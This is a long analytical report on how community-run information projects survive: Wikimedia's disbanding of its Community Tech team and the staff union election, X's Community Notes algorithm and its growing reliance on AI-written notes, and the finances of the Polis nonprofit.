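The Foundation said a central team had become a bottleneck because its engineers kept having to coordinate with other teams. It planned to make several teams responsible for wishes, keep one person to manage the requests, and spend as much on the work as before. It said this model had already succeeded. The bottleneck may have been real, since the Wishlist was working badly. But the Foundation had already spent two years asking other teams to take on wishes, and this was the clearest failure of the 2024 redesign.

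Editors were angry partly because members of the team had worked with them for years. Two of the engineers had been stewards, who hold some of the highest technical permissions on Wikimedia's sites. Many editors also believed that the Foundation was punishing union organisers. Within weeks, more than a thousand had signed a petition offering to join a strike if the union called one. Some suggested blocking the donation banners or locking the databases so that nobody could edit. *Wikipedia Workers in the UK Move to Unionise Amid Feud Over Sackings* (Sheera, 2026) quotes a signatory who urged others to stop their bots and "let the vandals in".

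### Was it retaliation?

The Foundation told The Register that the decision had nothing to do with the union and that it had dismissed nobody for joining discussions about one (*Wikipedia editors plot strike and banner sabotage after Wikimedia layoffs*).

Critics pointed to the timing and to who lost their jobs. Most of the Community Tech team were reportedly involved in the union, and so was Vibber, according to the former employee Jake Orlowitz. In *Big Tech’s Anti-Labor Playbook Has Come for Wikipedia* (2026), Orlowitz compares the dismissals with those at Twitter, Meta and Google, and accuses the Foundation of getting rid of both the engineers who understood its systems and those who were organising.

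Some evidence points the other way. Mitchsavl and colleagues report that the Foundation's leaders decided to disband the team in September 2025, five months before the union went public. They are unlikely to have invented a fact that helps the Foundation, since their article is very critical of it and one of them, Datta, later called for Meehan's resignation. Davis, the most visible organiser, still had his job in June. Vibber has described her departure and the end of Community Tech as separate incidents, though she did not say that either was innocent. In May the union acknowledged that it did not know why the Foundation had closed the team.

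A decision made in September can't have been a response to an announcement in February, so the case for retaliation against Community Tech is weaker than the timing first suggested. Retaliation is still possible, because managers could have known about the organising before February. The September date also raises another problem for the Foundation, because its leaders had eight months to consult volunteers and find new maintainers for the team's tools, and did neither before announcing the decision.

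### From refusal to a vote of 158 to 14

UK staff, who had joined the UTAW branch of the Communication Workers Union, asked for recognition first, on 24 June, according to UTAW's *UK Wikipedia Workers seek union recognition* (2026). US staff followed on 20 July. A large majority had signed cards authorising union representation, and they asked the Foundation to accept the cards as proof of support. Their deadline was 24 July, during Wikimania, where audience members repeatedly asked Meehan to agree on the spot. KQED's *Staff of San Francisco-Based Wikipedia Demand Union Recognition, Raise Concerns Over AI* (2026) quotes an organiser who also wanted workers to have a say in how the Foundation uses AI.

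On 27 July, the day after the conference ended, the Foundation refused to recognise the union voluntarily and asked for a secret ballot under the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees union elections. 404 Media's *Wikimedia Will Not Voluntarily Recognize Union a Supermajority of Its Workers Want* reports that the Foundation's main reason was that some employees had felt pressured to support the union. Wales made the same argument, writing that organisers knew who had signed a card and that nobody would think it fair if a company kept a list of who had pledged not to join a union.

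That is a reasonable argument for a secret ballot, but the union saw the refusal as a way to gain time for a campaign against it. The Foundation made this easier to believe by hiring Littler Mendelson, a law firm known for opposing unions at Starbucks and Amazon. Wales had assured volunteers that no such firm was involved. When he learned otherwise, he recommended firing it immediately, but after speaking to the Foundation's leaders he said he was satisfied with the firm's work. In late August the Foundation still had not said when it hired the firm.

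The Foundation agreed to the terms of an election in early August, and the board counted the ballots on 3 September, 38 days after the refusal. Wiki Workers United (2026) reported 158 votes in favour and 14 against, with 213 people eligible. So 74 per cent of eligible staff voted yes, and the union would have won even if everyone who stayed away had voted no. The secret ballot leaves little doubt that the cards reflected what most of the staff wanted, though a few people may well have felt pressured to sign them.

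The win covers fewer than a third of the Foundation's roughly 700 employees, who live in 44 countries. In Britain, where a different company, Safeguard Global, is the formal employer, the dispute is over whom the union may represent. The union wants to include everyone, but Safeguard wants to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources staff, whom it considers to have a conflict of interest. After talks failed, the dispute went to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that settles such cases. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) gives a hearing date of 29 October and says a decision is due by 20 November.

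The US staff still need a contract. When CWA, the American union they joined, announced the result, Davis said members were starting to work out their bargaining goals. A first contract can take years. *Wikimedia Foundation staff develop union and Wikimedia user community reacts* (Shushugah, 2026), an essay by a union supporter, warns that some employers accept an election and then stall negotiations until enthusiasm fades.

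### What leverage each side had

The petition's signers were a tiny part of the community, but an unusually active one. KQED counted 1,190 signatures from people who had made about 17.6 million edits in total, an average of nearly 15,000 each. By late June, the signers included 55 of English Wikipedia's 817 administrators. If people like these stopped working, vandalism and spam would probably stay up longer.

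A strike would still have been hard to sustain. Volunteers had no wages to lose, so they could join easily, but editors who disagreed could keep working and undo much of the effect. Signing a petition also commits people to little. Readers would have suffered first, and the strikers would have been damaging an encyclopedia that many of them had spent years building. Blocking the banners would have put more direct pressure on the Foundation, which gets most of its income from small donations. But the Foundation controls the servers and could have reversed the change, as it did with Superprotect. It also had reserves worth about a year's spending.

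The union won its election without calling a strike. In response to the protests, the Foundation dropped the focus areas and agreed to bring back an annual vote on individual wishes. It refused to restore the team, and it did not recognise the union until staff had voted. Volunteers could embarrass the Foundation into changing a process, but they had much less power over whom it employed.

US law now requires the Foundation to bargain in good faith with the staff union over pay, hours and working conditions, a legal right that volunteers lack. The Foundation does not have to accept any particular demand, and managers normally keep the right to decide what to build. A contract could require good cause for a dismissal or notice before a layoff, but it probably couldn't have forced the Foundation to keep a Wishlist team. Employees of Wikimedia Germany, a separate charity, have stronger rights.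 Shushugah explains that their elected works council must approve hiring, firing and transfers, and can block new internal software.

### Why a fork is easy in law and hard in practice

Volunteers who give up on the Foundation can leave and take a copy of the encyclopedia with them. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the articles, MediaWiki is free software, and the Foundation regularly publishes copies of the database for anyone to download.

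Like any fork, the new site would start without Wikipedia's name, its servers and most of its readers. The public database copies also leave out passwords and email addresses, so every editor would need to sign up again. Most of all, the new site would need editors to move at the same time. An editor who leaves alone gives up her readers and collaborators, so even if thousands of editors would prefer the fork, each has good reason to wait for the others.

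The best-known attempt began in February 2002, when the Spanish edition was less than a year old. Wikipedia still belonged to Bomis, a company that Wales co-owned. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, mentioned on a mailing list that Bomis might start selling advertisements. Spanish editors were already unhappy about how much control the Americans had. Most of the active ones, led by Edgar Enyedy, copied the articles to a server at the University of Seville and started the Enciclopedia Libre Universal en Español.

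The fork, Enciclopedia Libre, at first grew faster than Spanish Wikipedia, which its founders had left, and stayed larger for about two years. But Spanish Wikipedia slowly attracted new editors, helped by the fame of the wider project, and overtook the fork in 2004. It now has more than two million articles, many times as many as Enciclopedia Libre.

The people who left may still have got what they wanted. Wales ruled out advertising, and Wikipedia moved from a .com address to a .org one later in 2002. How much the split contributed is disputed, since editors of other editions also opposed advertising. But losing most of an edition's volunteers at once must have made the risk of a fork hard to ignore. A threat to fork can work even if the fork would eventually fail, as long as it comes from enough people that losing them would hurt the project.

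That threat is less believable today. In 2002 a university could host the whole fork, because Spanish Wikipedia was small and had few readers. A full copy of Wikipedia in 2026 would need a rich and trusted host. The history of Wikivoyage shows how much the host matters. German and Italian editors of Wikitravel, a travel guide owned by the company Internet Brands, started Wikivoyage as a fork in 2006. Most of the active English-language editors joined them in 2012, when Wikivoyage moved to the Wikimedia Foundation's servers, and the site has lasted. Editors leaving the Foundation would have to find another host of that size.

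### What money could not settle

Community Tech was cheap by the Foundation's standards. At the Foundation's average cost per employee, six people would cost about $1 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of its spending. The Foundation also said it would keep spending the same amount on wishes, so it wasn't closing the team for lack of money.

Yet a month after the announcement, the tools the team had maintained still had no new maintainers. The deputy head of technology had listed them and promised to assign them later. Of the nine wishes that had been in progress, former team members were continuing with only two. Barkeep49 cites another editor's estimate that volunteers could lose 10,000 hours of work, about a year's work for five engineers. The Foundation disputes that any hours will be lost, but by June it had not explained where the other teams would find the time.

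None of the tools is known to have failed as a result, so the harm may turn out to be small. But the Foundation lost knowledge of how the tools worked and the trust of the people who used them. These losses don't appear in its accounts and are hard to reverse with money. Someone who has maintained a program for years knows which old faults are dangerous and whom to ask about them, and a new team with the same budget has to learn this.

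Some of the knowledge remained available because the code is open. In June, Wiki Project Med, a separate charity that supports medical content on Wikipedia, offered to pay for work on wishes that the Foundation's teams didn't take up, and Vibber joined its programmers part-time. Outsiders need little help from the Foundation to build small tools that run in an editor's browser. Larger changes to MediaWiki have to pass the Foundation's review before they run on its servers, so a charity that supplies programmers still can't decide what software Wikipedia uses.

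The Foundation will hold the first vote under its new wishlist system from 8 to 24 January 2027. *Community Wishlist rebooted, a new pie chart tool* (Mitchsavl and Headbomb, 2026) reports that staff will rank the wishes by votes, and the Foundation will then choose which ones to work on. Barkeep49 had asked the Foundation to publish the team and expected date for each wish, and the name of a maintainer for every tool that Community Tech left behind. With that information, volunteers could see within a year whether several teams with other priorities do as much for them as one dedicated team did.

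## Can Community Notes last when one company owns the system?

X pays for the servers and engineers behind Community Notes, and unpaid volunteers rate the notes and write many of them. The programme has no foundation, elected board or donation banners. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot at Twitter (now X). Twitter renamed it Community Notes in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, and notes began appearing under posts for everyone to see.

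Volunteers have real power over one decision, which is what notes the public sees. X decides nearly everything else, including whether the programme continues.

### How a note reaches the public

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that Community Notes contributors must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. Newcomers can only rate other people's notes until they earn the right to write their own by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts.

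A writer picks a post that seems misleading and adds a short explanation, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A scoring program then classifies the note as helpful, not helpful or needing more ratings. The public sees only the helpful notes, which appear under the post. Most notes remain in the "needs more ratings" category.

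Contributors can see notes that the public can't, so a bad draft can do harm even if it is never published. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly claimed a video of a Boston protest was from 2017. The note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

### Why a popular note can fail

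Birdwatch first used a simple vote, in which a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be helpful. An organised group could win such a vote by turning up in numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, by adding four things:

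predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, without labels for who is on the left or right. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoints. The last term raises the prediction if a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ.

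The program also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily in the first three terms than in the viewpoints. It therefore attributes as much of a note's popularity as it can to shared viewpoint, and only the remainder counts towards the note's own score. In the 2022 version, a note appeared in public if that score was at least 0.40 and counted as not helpful if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

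Suppose the overall average is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Nine people with viewpoint +1 find a note helpful, and one person with viewpoint −1 does not. If *s* is the note's own score and *v* its viewpoint, a perfect prediction requires:

0.3 + *s* + *v* = 1

0.3 + *s* − *v* = 0

The solution is *s* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5. The note fails, although 90 per cent of its raters liked it and it would have passed the old vote.

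Now suppose five people from each side rate a second note, and four on each side find it helpful. The ratings don't differ by viewpoint, so *v* is 0 and *s* is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This note passes, though the old rule would have rejected it for having only 80 per cent support. The penalties reduce both scores slightly but don't change either result.

The uneven penalty matters most when only one side has voted. If ten people with viewpoint +1 all like a note, the ratings show only that *s* and *v* add up to about 0.7. Because the penalty on viewpoint is smaller, the program assigns nearly 0.6 to viewpoint (*v*) and about 0.1 to the note itself (*s*). More likes from the same side would not help the note.

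The program runs this calculation twice. After the first round, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66 per cent of the time. It also drops people who had written too many poor notes. In the original data, these filters removed about half of the raters.

In Twitter's own tests, users who saw the selected notes during normal use were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts than users who did not. In its survey, Republicans found notes chosen by the new method about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler ones, while Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

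X has since changed many details. In 2022 a note needed five ratings to get a verdict, but it now effectively needs ten before it can appear. A separate check holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines. X tested a new scoring method in November 2025 because of complaints about slowness, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's decisions about content. X has kept the central requirement that a note have support from people with different viewpoints.

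One drawback of that idea, whoever owns the system, is that an accurate correction can fail because one side dislikes it. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with data on political divisions in 13 countries. They conclude that the formula tends to leave the most divisive posts without a note.

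During the vote count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, for example, Musk and several right-wing influencers promoted claims that officials were rigging it against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, law enforcement and California's governor disputed the claims, and both people and bots proposed notes. The researcher Renée DiResta recounts in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that none of the notes passed. Musk owns the platform, but nobody needed to interfere to stop them, because the formula keeps a note from passing whenever enough raters on one side object.

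### What X has opened, and what it keeps

Community Notes is unusually open for a feature of a commercial social network, but its open parts cannot show notes to readers on their own.

| Part | Who can use it | If X withdrew it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | Anyone | Existing copies would still work |
| Notes and ratings | Anyone can download them, after a 48-hour delay | Old copies would survive, but nobody would get new data |
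| The space under posts | X alone | Notes would lose their readers |
| Contributor accounts | People who meet X's conditions | Volunteers would have to regroup elsewhere |
| The connection for AI writers | Developers who accept X's terms | Their bots could no longer submit notes |

The code has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. X's *Open-source code* page explains how to run it on the public data and reproduce X's scores. Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing if the company secretly favoured some notes in the scoring, but they would find it much harder to check whether X admits contributors fairly.

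Outsiders can inspect the system but have little say in running it. X tells programmers that it is more likely to accept changes to the documentation than to the scoring code, although it is looking for ways to make scoring code changes easier. Researchers also depend on the company for new data. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, warned readers of their public tracker that X's data feed "occasionally pauses without explanation."

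A fork of Community Notes would have the formula and millions of old ratings, but unlike a fork of Wikipedia, which would have an encyclopedia to offer, it would have only comments on posts that people read somewhere else. A browser extension could display the notes, but the programme's main purpose is to reach the people most likely to believe a false post, and they are probably among the least likely to install it.

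Community Notes therefore falls well short of the fifth test of survival, that no single party can end it. X could end the programme but so far has not. Musk has accused it of being "gamed by governments & legacy media", yet the company has kept running and developing it. X has a practical reason to keep it, since volunteers do work the company would otherwise have to pay for.

### How much work volunteers do

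*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, gives a sense of how much time volunteers give. It covers about 33.6 million ratings over the seven months to March 2026 and assumes that each took a minute and a half. At that rate, volunteers spent 840,000 hours on rating alone, roughly as much as 700 full-time employees would work in the same period.

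Most of that effort produces nothing the public can see. Notes by human writers drew 908 ratings, or about 23 hours of rating, for every note that appeared. Writing probably takes much less time, so the scarcest resource is people willing to rate.

Enrolment figures overstate the size of the workforce. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted almost 1.3 million people enrolled in 2025, and R Street counted 1.4 million in March 2026. By Indicator's count, only about 280,000 had ever written a note. In a typical month of 2024, 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote one, less than a tenth of the number of active users on Wikipedia. The top 1 per cent of authors wrote almost a third of that year's helpful notes, and the top 7.5 per cent wrote half.

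Several measures then worsened. The figures for notes and authors come from Indicator (2025), and the others from its earlier analysis.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Notes written | Down 26% in January–October 2025, compared with the same months of 2024 |
| Monthly authors | Down 8.4% in 2025 |
| Share of notes shown to the public | From 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025 |
| Authors still active six months after their first note | From 63% of those who started in early 2023 to 44% of those who started in late 2024 |

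The number of notes fell faster than the number of authors, so the people who stayed were also writing less. The decline seems to have levelled off after that. R Street found that human writers produced between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear trend.

One possible cause of the decline is that people get discouraged when nobody sees their work. Indicator's analysis tested this by comparing new authors whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below. The notes should have been about equally good, but only the first group's were published. Having a note published made authors 5 per cent more likely to write another, an effect small enough that it can explain only a little of the decline. Some users may also have turned to Grok, X's chatbot, for fact checks.

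Even successful notes often arrive late. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one estimate that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has reached about 80 per cent of its audience. Another study they cite found that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never got a visible one. In R Street's more recent data, the median time between a note being written and getting its first verdict was about six hours, counting only the minority of notes that got one. A tenth of those took nearly two days or longer.

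### What AI writers added

X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Developers can connect a program that receives posts users seem to want a note on, drafts a correction and submits it. A new bot must first pass automatic checks that its links work, its language isn't abusive and its notes are likely to be helpful. Its daily quota then depends on how well its notes do. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear, and AI writers cannot rate notes.

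The R Street study was an early attempt to measure the results. It identified 27 approved AI accounts in X's public data and compared the 24 that had written anything with human writers over the seven months to March 2026.

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | About 392,000 |
| Share shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
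| Helpful share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per visible note | 304 | 908 |

AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. AI notes on political subjects appeared 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for human notes. Raters were less likely to reject an AI note as biased or argumentative than a human one. Their most common objection to AI notes was that the post didn't need one, often because the bot had taken a joke literally.

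R Street concluded that AI notes were better. They were clearly more successful, but bots and people were doing different jobs. Bots choose from posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post. The interface for AI writers also limits them to posts they consider misleading. Nearly a fifth of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, and these count in the human total. A fair comparison would give people and bots the same posts.

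The study also estimated that another 6,193 AI notes would have appeared if volunteers had given every AI note enough ratings for a verdict. This assumes that the notes without a verdict were as good as those with one, but some may have had few ratings because hardly anyone saw the posts they were on.

R Street wrote that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, though it acknowledged elsewhere that it could not tell who ran the accounts. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 per cent of the visible notes so far that month. It made a similar assumption, describing the people behind such bots as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

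### When X became the largest writer

By June 2026, X's own bots were writing most of the Community Notes that the public saw. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), published in September by the programme's own engineers, describes X's system, the Community Writer. In June it produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those the public saw. By September its six accounts were writing 55 per cent of visible notes, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*.

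The engineers say their bots follow the same rules as everyone else's. The bots submit notes through the same public connection, have the same quotas and need approval from the same human raters. The code is open, so others can study or run it.

But equal rules don't remove X's advantages. In June the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and got about 3,600 accepted. An outsider would have to pay for the computing behind every draft, including the 98 per cent that weren't accepted. The Community Writer also uses Grok, including a version trained specially to write notes, and can search everything public on X. DiResta, who built a bot to correct election rumours, would have to pay to use Grok or search X. Many government websites also block her bot, so it often can't use what officials have published until a journalist reports it.

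X's bots succeed mainly by submitting many notes quickly, and their notes don't seem to be unusually good. If deleted notes are counted, about 9 per cent of what they submit becomes visible. DiResta found that this rate was similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

Readers have gained from AI note writers. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent between the start of September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and September 2026. They describe AI notes as an addition to what people write, pointing out that 42 per cent of posts with a visible note had no human-written note at all.

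Their figures also suggest that fewer human-written notes reached the public. For every 100 notes X showed a day at the start, it showed 186 a year later. Its own bots wrote 55 per cent of those, or about 102. That leaves 84 for human writers and all other bots combined, so the number of human-written notes shown must have fallen by at least 16 per cent. The estimate is rough because the two figures' dates don't match exactly. The bots may not have caused the decline, since human participation was falling before they came. But if X switched its bots off and nothing else changed, readers would see fewer notes than they did before AI writers started.

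This makes the programme more dependent on X than it was in 2024, when the company supplied the servers, the code and the audience. X now also supplies most of the visible notes. Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and human raters are the main part of the design that still does so.

Raters are also the part of the system under most strain. In October 2026, 88 per cent of all notes were waiting for more ratings, a share that had hardly changed in three years. The Community Writer deletes notes that are doing badly to save raters' time, and its notes used only 22 per cent of ratings in June. R Street suggested also adding AI raters, whose ratings would count for less than people's, to deal with the backlog. That would probably get more notes published. But if X ran those raters too, it would be helping to choose among corrections it had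 mostly written, and readers who distrust the company would have little reason to trust the result.

A small group could also weaken the human check. Mohammadi and colleagues describe simulations in which a small proportion of bad raters, such as people who mark down notes from the other side, kept helpful notes from appearing. A shrinking pool of volunteers would make it easier for such a group to block notes.

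### Do copies make the method safer?

Other companies have adopted the idea. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with user-written notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports that Meta built its version on X's open-source algorithm. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes. YouTube has said it is running one too, but Indicator found no visible sign of it in 2025.

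In September 2026, Meta's *Community Notes* page still listed the United States as the only country with a full launch. The company was signing up contributors for tests in 16 Latin American countries but had not yet published notes there. Meta's rules resemble X's. Each note needs a link to a source, people who have disagreed in the past must agree that it is helpful, and a contributor's ratings count only after the first ten. Advertisements are exempt from notes, and a note doesn't reduce how widely a post can spread.

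Meta told Indicator that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under its American fact-checking programme, but that figure does not show which posts get notes. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, worried in the same report that the most important and divisive claims would go without one. The Oversight Board had similar doubts about expansion abroad, because notes are slow, few and dependent on reliable information from elsewhere. It recommended criteria for deciding when Meta should keep the feature out of a country.

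Copying protects the method itself. If X closed Community Notes, other companies would still have the formula in their systems and engineers who know how to run it. Open code made the copying much easier, and few ideas for improving public information have spread so quickly to services of this size.

A new platform can copy the Community Notes formula in a day, but the formula needs data on who usually disagrees with whom, and collecting that data takes many ratings by the same people. X's contributors can't bring their rating histories to Facebook. On Meta's services, contributors who leave the programme also lose their published notes, which disappear at once and are permanently deleted after 30 days.

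The copies also share some of the original's weaknesses. They rely on agreement between opposing sides, so they are likely to miss many of the same divisive posts. Each has a single owner who can end it. The owners may not act independently, since Meta and TikTok both launched their versions while the party governing the United States was hostile to professional fact-checkers. A change in political pressure could lead several companies to drop the feature at once.

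Silverman and Mantzarlis point out that Meta and TikTok are less open about data than X, and this is the main way in which their copies of Community Notes are worse. Researchers could see the fall in X's volunteers during 2025 and the takeover by bots in 2026 because X published every note and rating. If the same happened at Meta, the public would probably not find out unless the company announced it.

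## How has Polis survived as a small nonprofit open-source project?

Polis has survived because it is cheap to run and a few private donors have given large sums at irregular intervals. The nonprofit behind it spent about $549,000 in 2024, roughly what the Wikimedia Foundation spends in a day. National governments have used the software for about a decade, but their payments seem to have covered very little of its upkeep.

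Polis has had much more influence than its budget would suggest. The nonprofit wrote in its 2022 tax return, summarised by Cause IQ, that Twitter's engineers had publicly credited Polis as an inspiration for Community Notes and had worked with its team for a year. It reported no income from services in the same return.

### How Polis finds agreement

An organiser asks a question and usually writes a few statements to start. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, and can add their own. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page gives a limit of 140 characters per statement. The order in which statements appear is partly random, but the software is more likely to show those that are new, have broad support, or help to show where a voter stands.

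Suppose six residents vote on four ideas for their town.

| Voter | Close the main street to cars | Build a bigger car park | Make the school crossing safer | Run buses later at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Ben | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Chloe | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Dan | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Pass |
| Ella | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
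| Femi | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Pass |

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with such a table. It turns each agree into 1, each disagree into −1 and each pass into 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average of the other votes on it. It then draws a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike appear close together. Finally it tries dividing the map into two, three, four or five groups, and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated ones. Here it would put Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan in one group, and Ella and Femi in the other. (The real software ignores anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, so this town would need a longer list.)

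To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely each group is to agree with a statement:

estimated agreement = (1 + number who agreed) ÷ (2 + number who voted)

The extra 1 and 2 start the estimate at one half before anyone votes and keep two or three early votes from counting as certainty. A pass counts as a vote. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates together, so a statement needs support in every group to score well.

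| Statement | Total who agree | First group | Second group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer crossing | 6 of 6 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 0.63 |
| Later buses | 4 of 6 | 4/6 | 2/4 | 0.33 |
| Close the street | 4 of 6 | 5/6 | 1/4 | 0.21 |
| Bigger car park | 2 of 6 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 0.13 |

Later buses and closing the street have the same number of supporters, so an ordinary poll would rank them equally. Polis ranks later buses higher because their support comes from both groups.

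This is close to the bridging-based ranking in Community Notes, but Polis also shows statements that fail to win support across groups. It reports which statements most distinguish each group, so the town council would learn that the car park divides people and who is on each side. The results don't show whether the six voters resemble the rest of the town, and the method may favour statements that are popular because they are bland. Organisers usually pass the results to officials or a citizens' meeting for discussion.

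### From company to nonprofit

Work on Polis began in 2012. *Pol.is & The Computational Democracy Project* (2023), a set of slides by Polis co-founder Colin Megill, lists the Occupy protests, Tahrir Square and Iran's Green Movement as background. All three had brought together huge crowds with many different views and no good way to work out what they agreed on.

Polis started as a company. MIT Technology Review's *The Internet Doesn’t Have to Be Bad for Democracy* (2017) called it "tiny, largely self-funded". According to early installation instructions, people who didn't want to run the software themselves could sign up for the company's hosted version, which came with advanced reports.

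In 2018 the founders set up the Computational Democracy Project, legally named Math & Democracy. Its *About Us* page describes it as a nonprofit continuation of Polis's open-source work. The move from company to nonprofit was gradual. When Small and colleagues published their account of the method in 2021, four of the five authors still listed the company, Polis Technologies, as an affiliation.

Becoming a charity gave Polis access to grants that a small company with few paying customers could hardly have attracted. Cause IQ lists grants of $650,000 through Fidelity Charitable and $250,000 through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts that wealthy people use to give to charities, often without being publicly named.

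A few people control the Polis nonprofit. In 2024 its board had three members: Megill, who was also the paid executive director, and two unpaid outsiders, Jeremy Howard and Ted Suzman. No membership elects them, and users have no vote.

### Five months from empty

Siviq, a website that publishes data from American nonprofits' tax returns, has the figures for 2024 and the years leading up to it.

| Year | Gifts and grants | Services | Total income |
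|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $650,000 | $180,000 | $830,000 |
| 2022 | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| 2023 | $0 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| 2024 | $2,373,000 | $0 | $2,383,000 |

The 2024 total includes about $10,500 of interest. In 2020, the nonprofit's entire reported income was $11, also interest.

Donors supplied 93 per cent of the money over these years, and services at most 7 per cent. The services share may be lower, because the 2024 return counts the $64,000 from 2023 as service income in one place and as contributions in another.

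Spending was much steadier than income. The nonprofit spent $353,000 in 2022 and $537,000 in 2023, when it ran a deficit of $472,000. It ended 2023 with $241,000, enough for a little over five months at that year's rate of spending.

Then the 2024 gifts arrived, including $123,000 in cryptocurrency. The public version of the tax return omits the donors' names. At the end of 2024 the nonprofit had $2.08 million, enough for 45 months at that year's rate of spending. By this measure it was better protected than the Wikimedia Foundation, whose net assets covered 18 months. But the Foundation can expect millions of people to give again next year, while Polis may go a year without a substantial gift.

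None of the $2.08 million came with restrictions, so the nonprofit can spend it on old bugs and security as well as new features. If spending stayed at the 2024 level and no more money came in, the savings would last until about autumn 2028. They would run out sooner if the nonprofit has used them to hire people.

### Free hosting and a possible paid tier

Anyone from a nonprofit, public body or academic institution can use the main hosted version for free. The Computational Democracy Project also offers services such as training, custom analysis, connecting Polis to another website, and running a whole consultation, according to its *Services* page. Clients can also fund features they need, such as accessibility improvements.

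These services suit clients who want something specific, but they do not cover ordinary maintenance. A city will pay more readily for a report on its own consultation than for a software update that helps every city, and writing the report takes staff time away from fixing the software.

The nonprofit has been planning a more regular source of income. In May 2026, a password-protected draft of a new Polis website listed Polis 2.0 as a product and included free, "Pro" and self-hosted options. Polis Pro would give governments and large organisations advanced analytics, their own branding, a single login for staff, tools for complying with European privacy law, and dedicated support. The draft had no prices and was unfinished in parts, so it is evidence of a plan rather than a launch.

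A paid tier would make sense because Polis now gives free hosting to governments, which are probably the users best able to pay. The nonprofit could charge for reliability and support while leaving the code open, much as with Wikimedia Enterprise. Like Wikimedia, it would be tempted to let the free version fall behind, and it would have more reason to do so because it has no steady stream of donations.

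### How few people keep it running

The 2024 return lists six employees, but few can have worked full time all year, since Megill earned $113,000 and the other five earned $112,000 between them. The nonprofit also paid $233,000 for outside services, of which about $151,000 went to its programmes and the rest to administration and fundraising. As with Wikipedia, nearly all the money pays for people, and information technology of all kinds cost only $21,000.

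Those people also run consultations, train facilitators and write guides, so only part of their time goes to maintaining the code. There were two employees in 2022. Volunteers added a little over 125 hours of programming that year, about three weeks' work for one person.

Losing a single specialist could therefore badly damage the project. In 2022 Christopher Small, the first author of the paper on the method, was the nonprofit's president and its only paid officer. By 2024 Megill was the only paid officer, and the return no longer listed Small as an officer. Small may still have been contributing, but the change shows how completely the leadership of such a small organisation can turn over in two years.

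Programmers have kept working on the Polis code. Ecosyste.ms' *Polis* entry shows that they were still adding to it in March 2025, when it had 304 open issues, a mixture of reported faults and requests. A copy of the code from August 2026 contains 9,290 commits, or saved sets of changes, though some may be the copier's own. That averages about 13 a week since 2012, but the pace may have been uneven, and a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a new component.

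Between those two dates, the project gained a Python machine-learning service and a new login system. The nonprofit had the 2024 gifts to spend by then, so the money probably helped, though the code doesn't record who paid for what.

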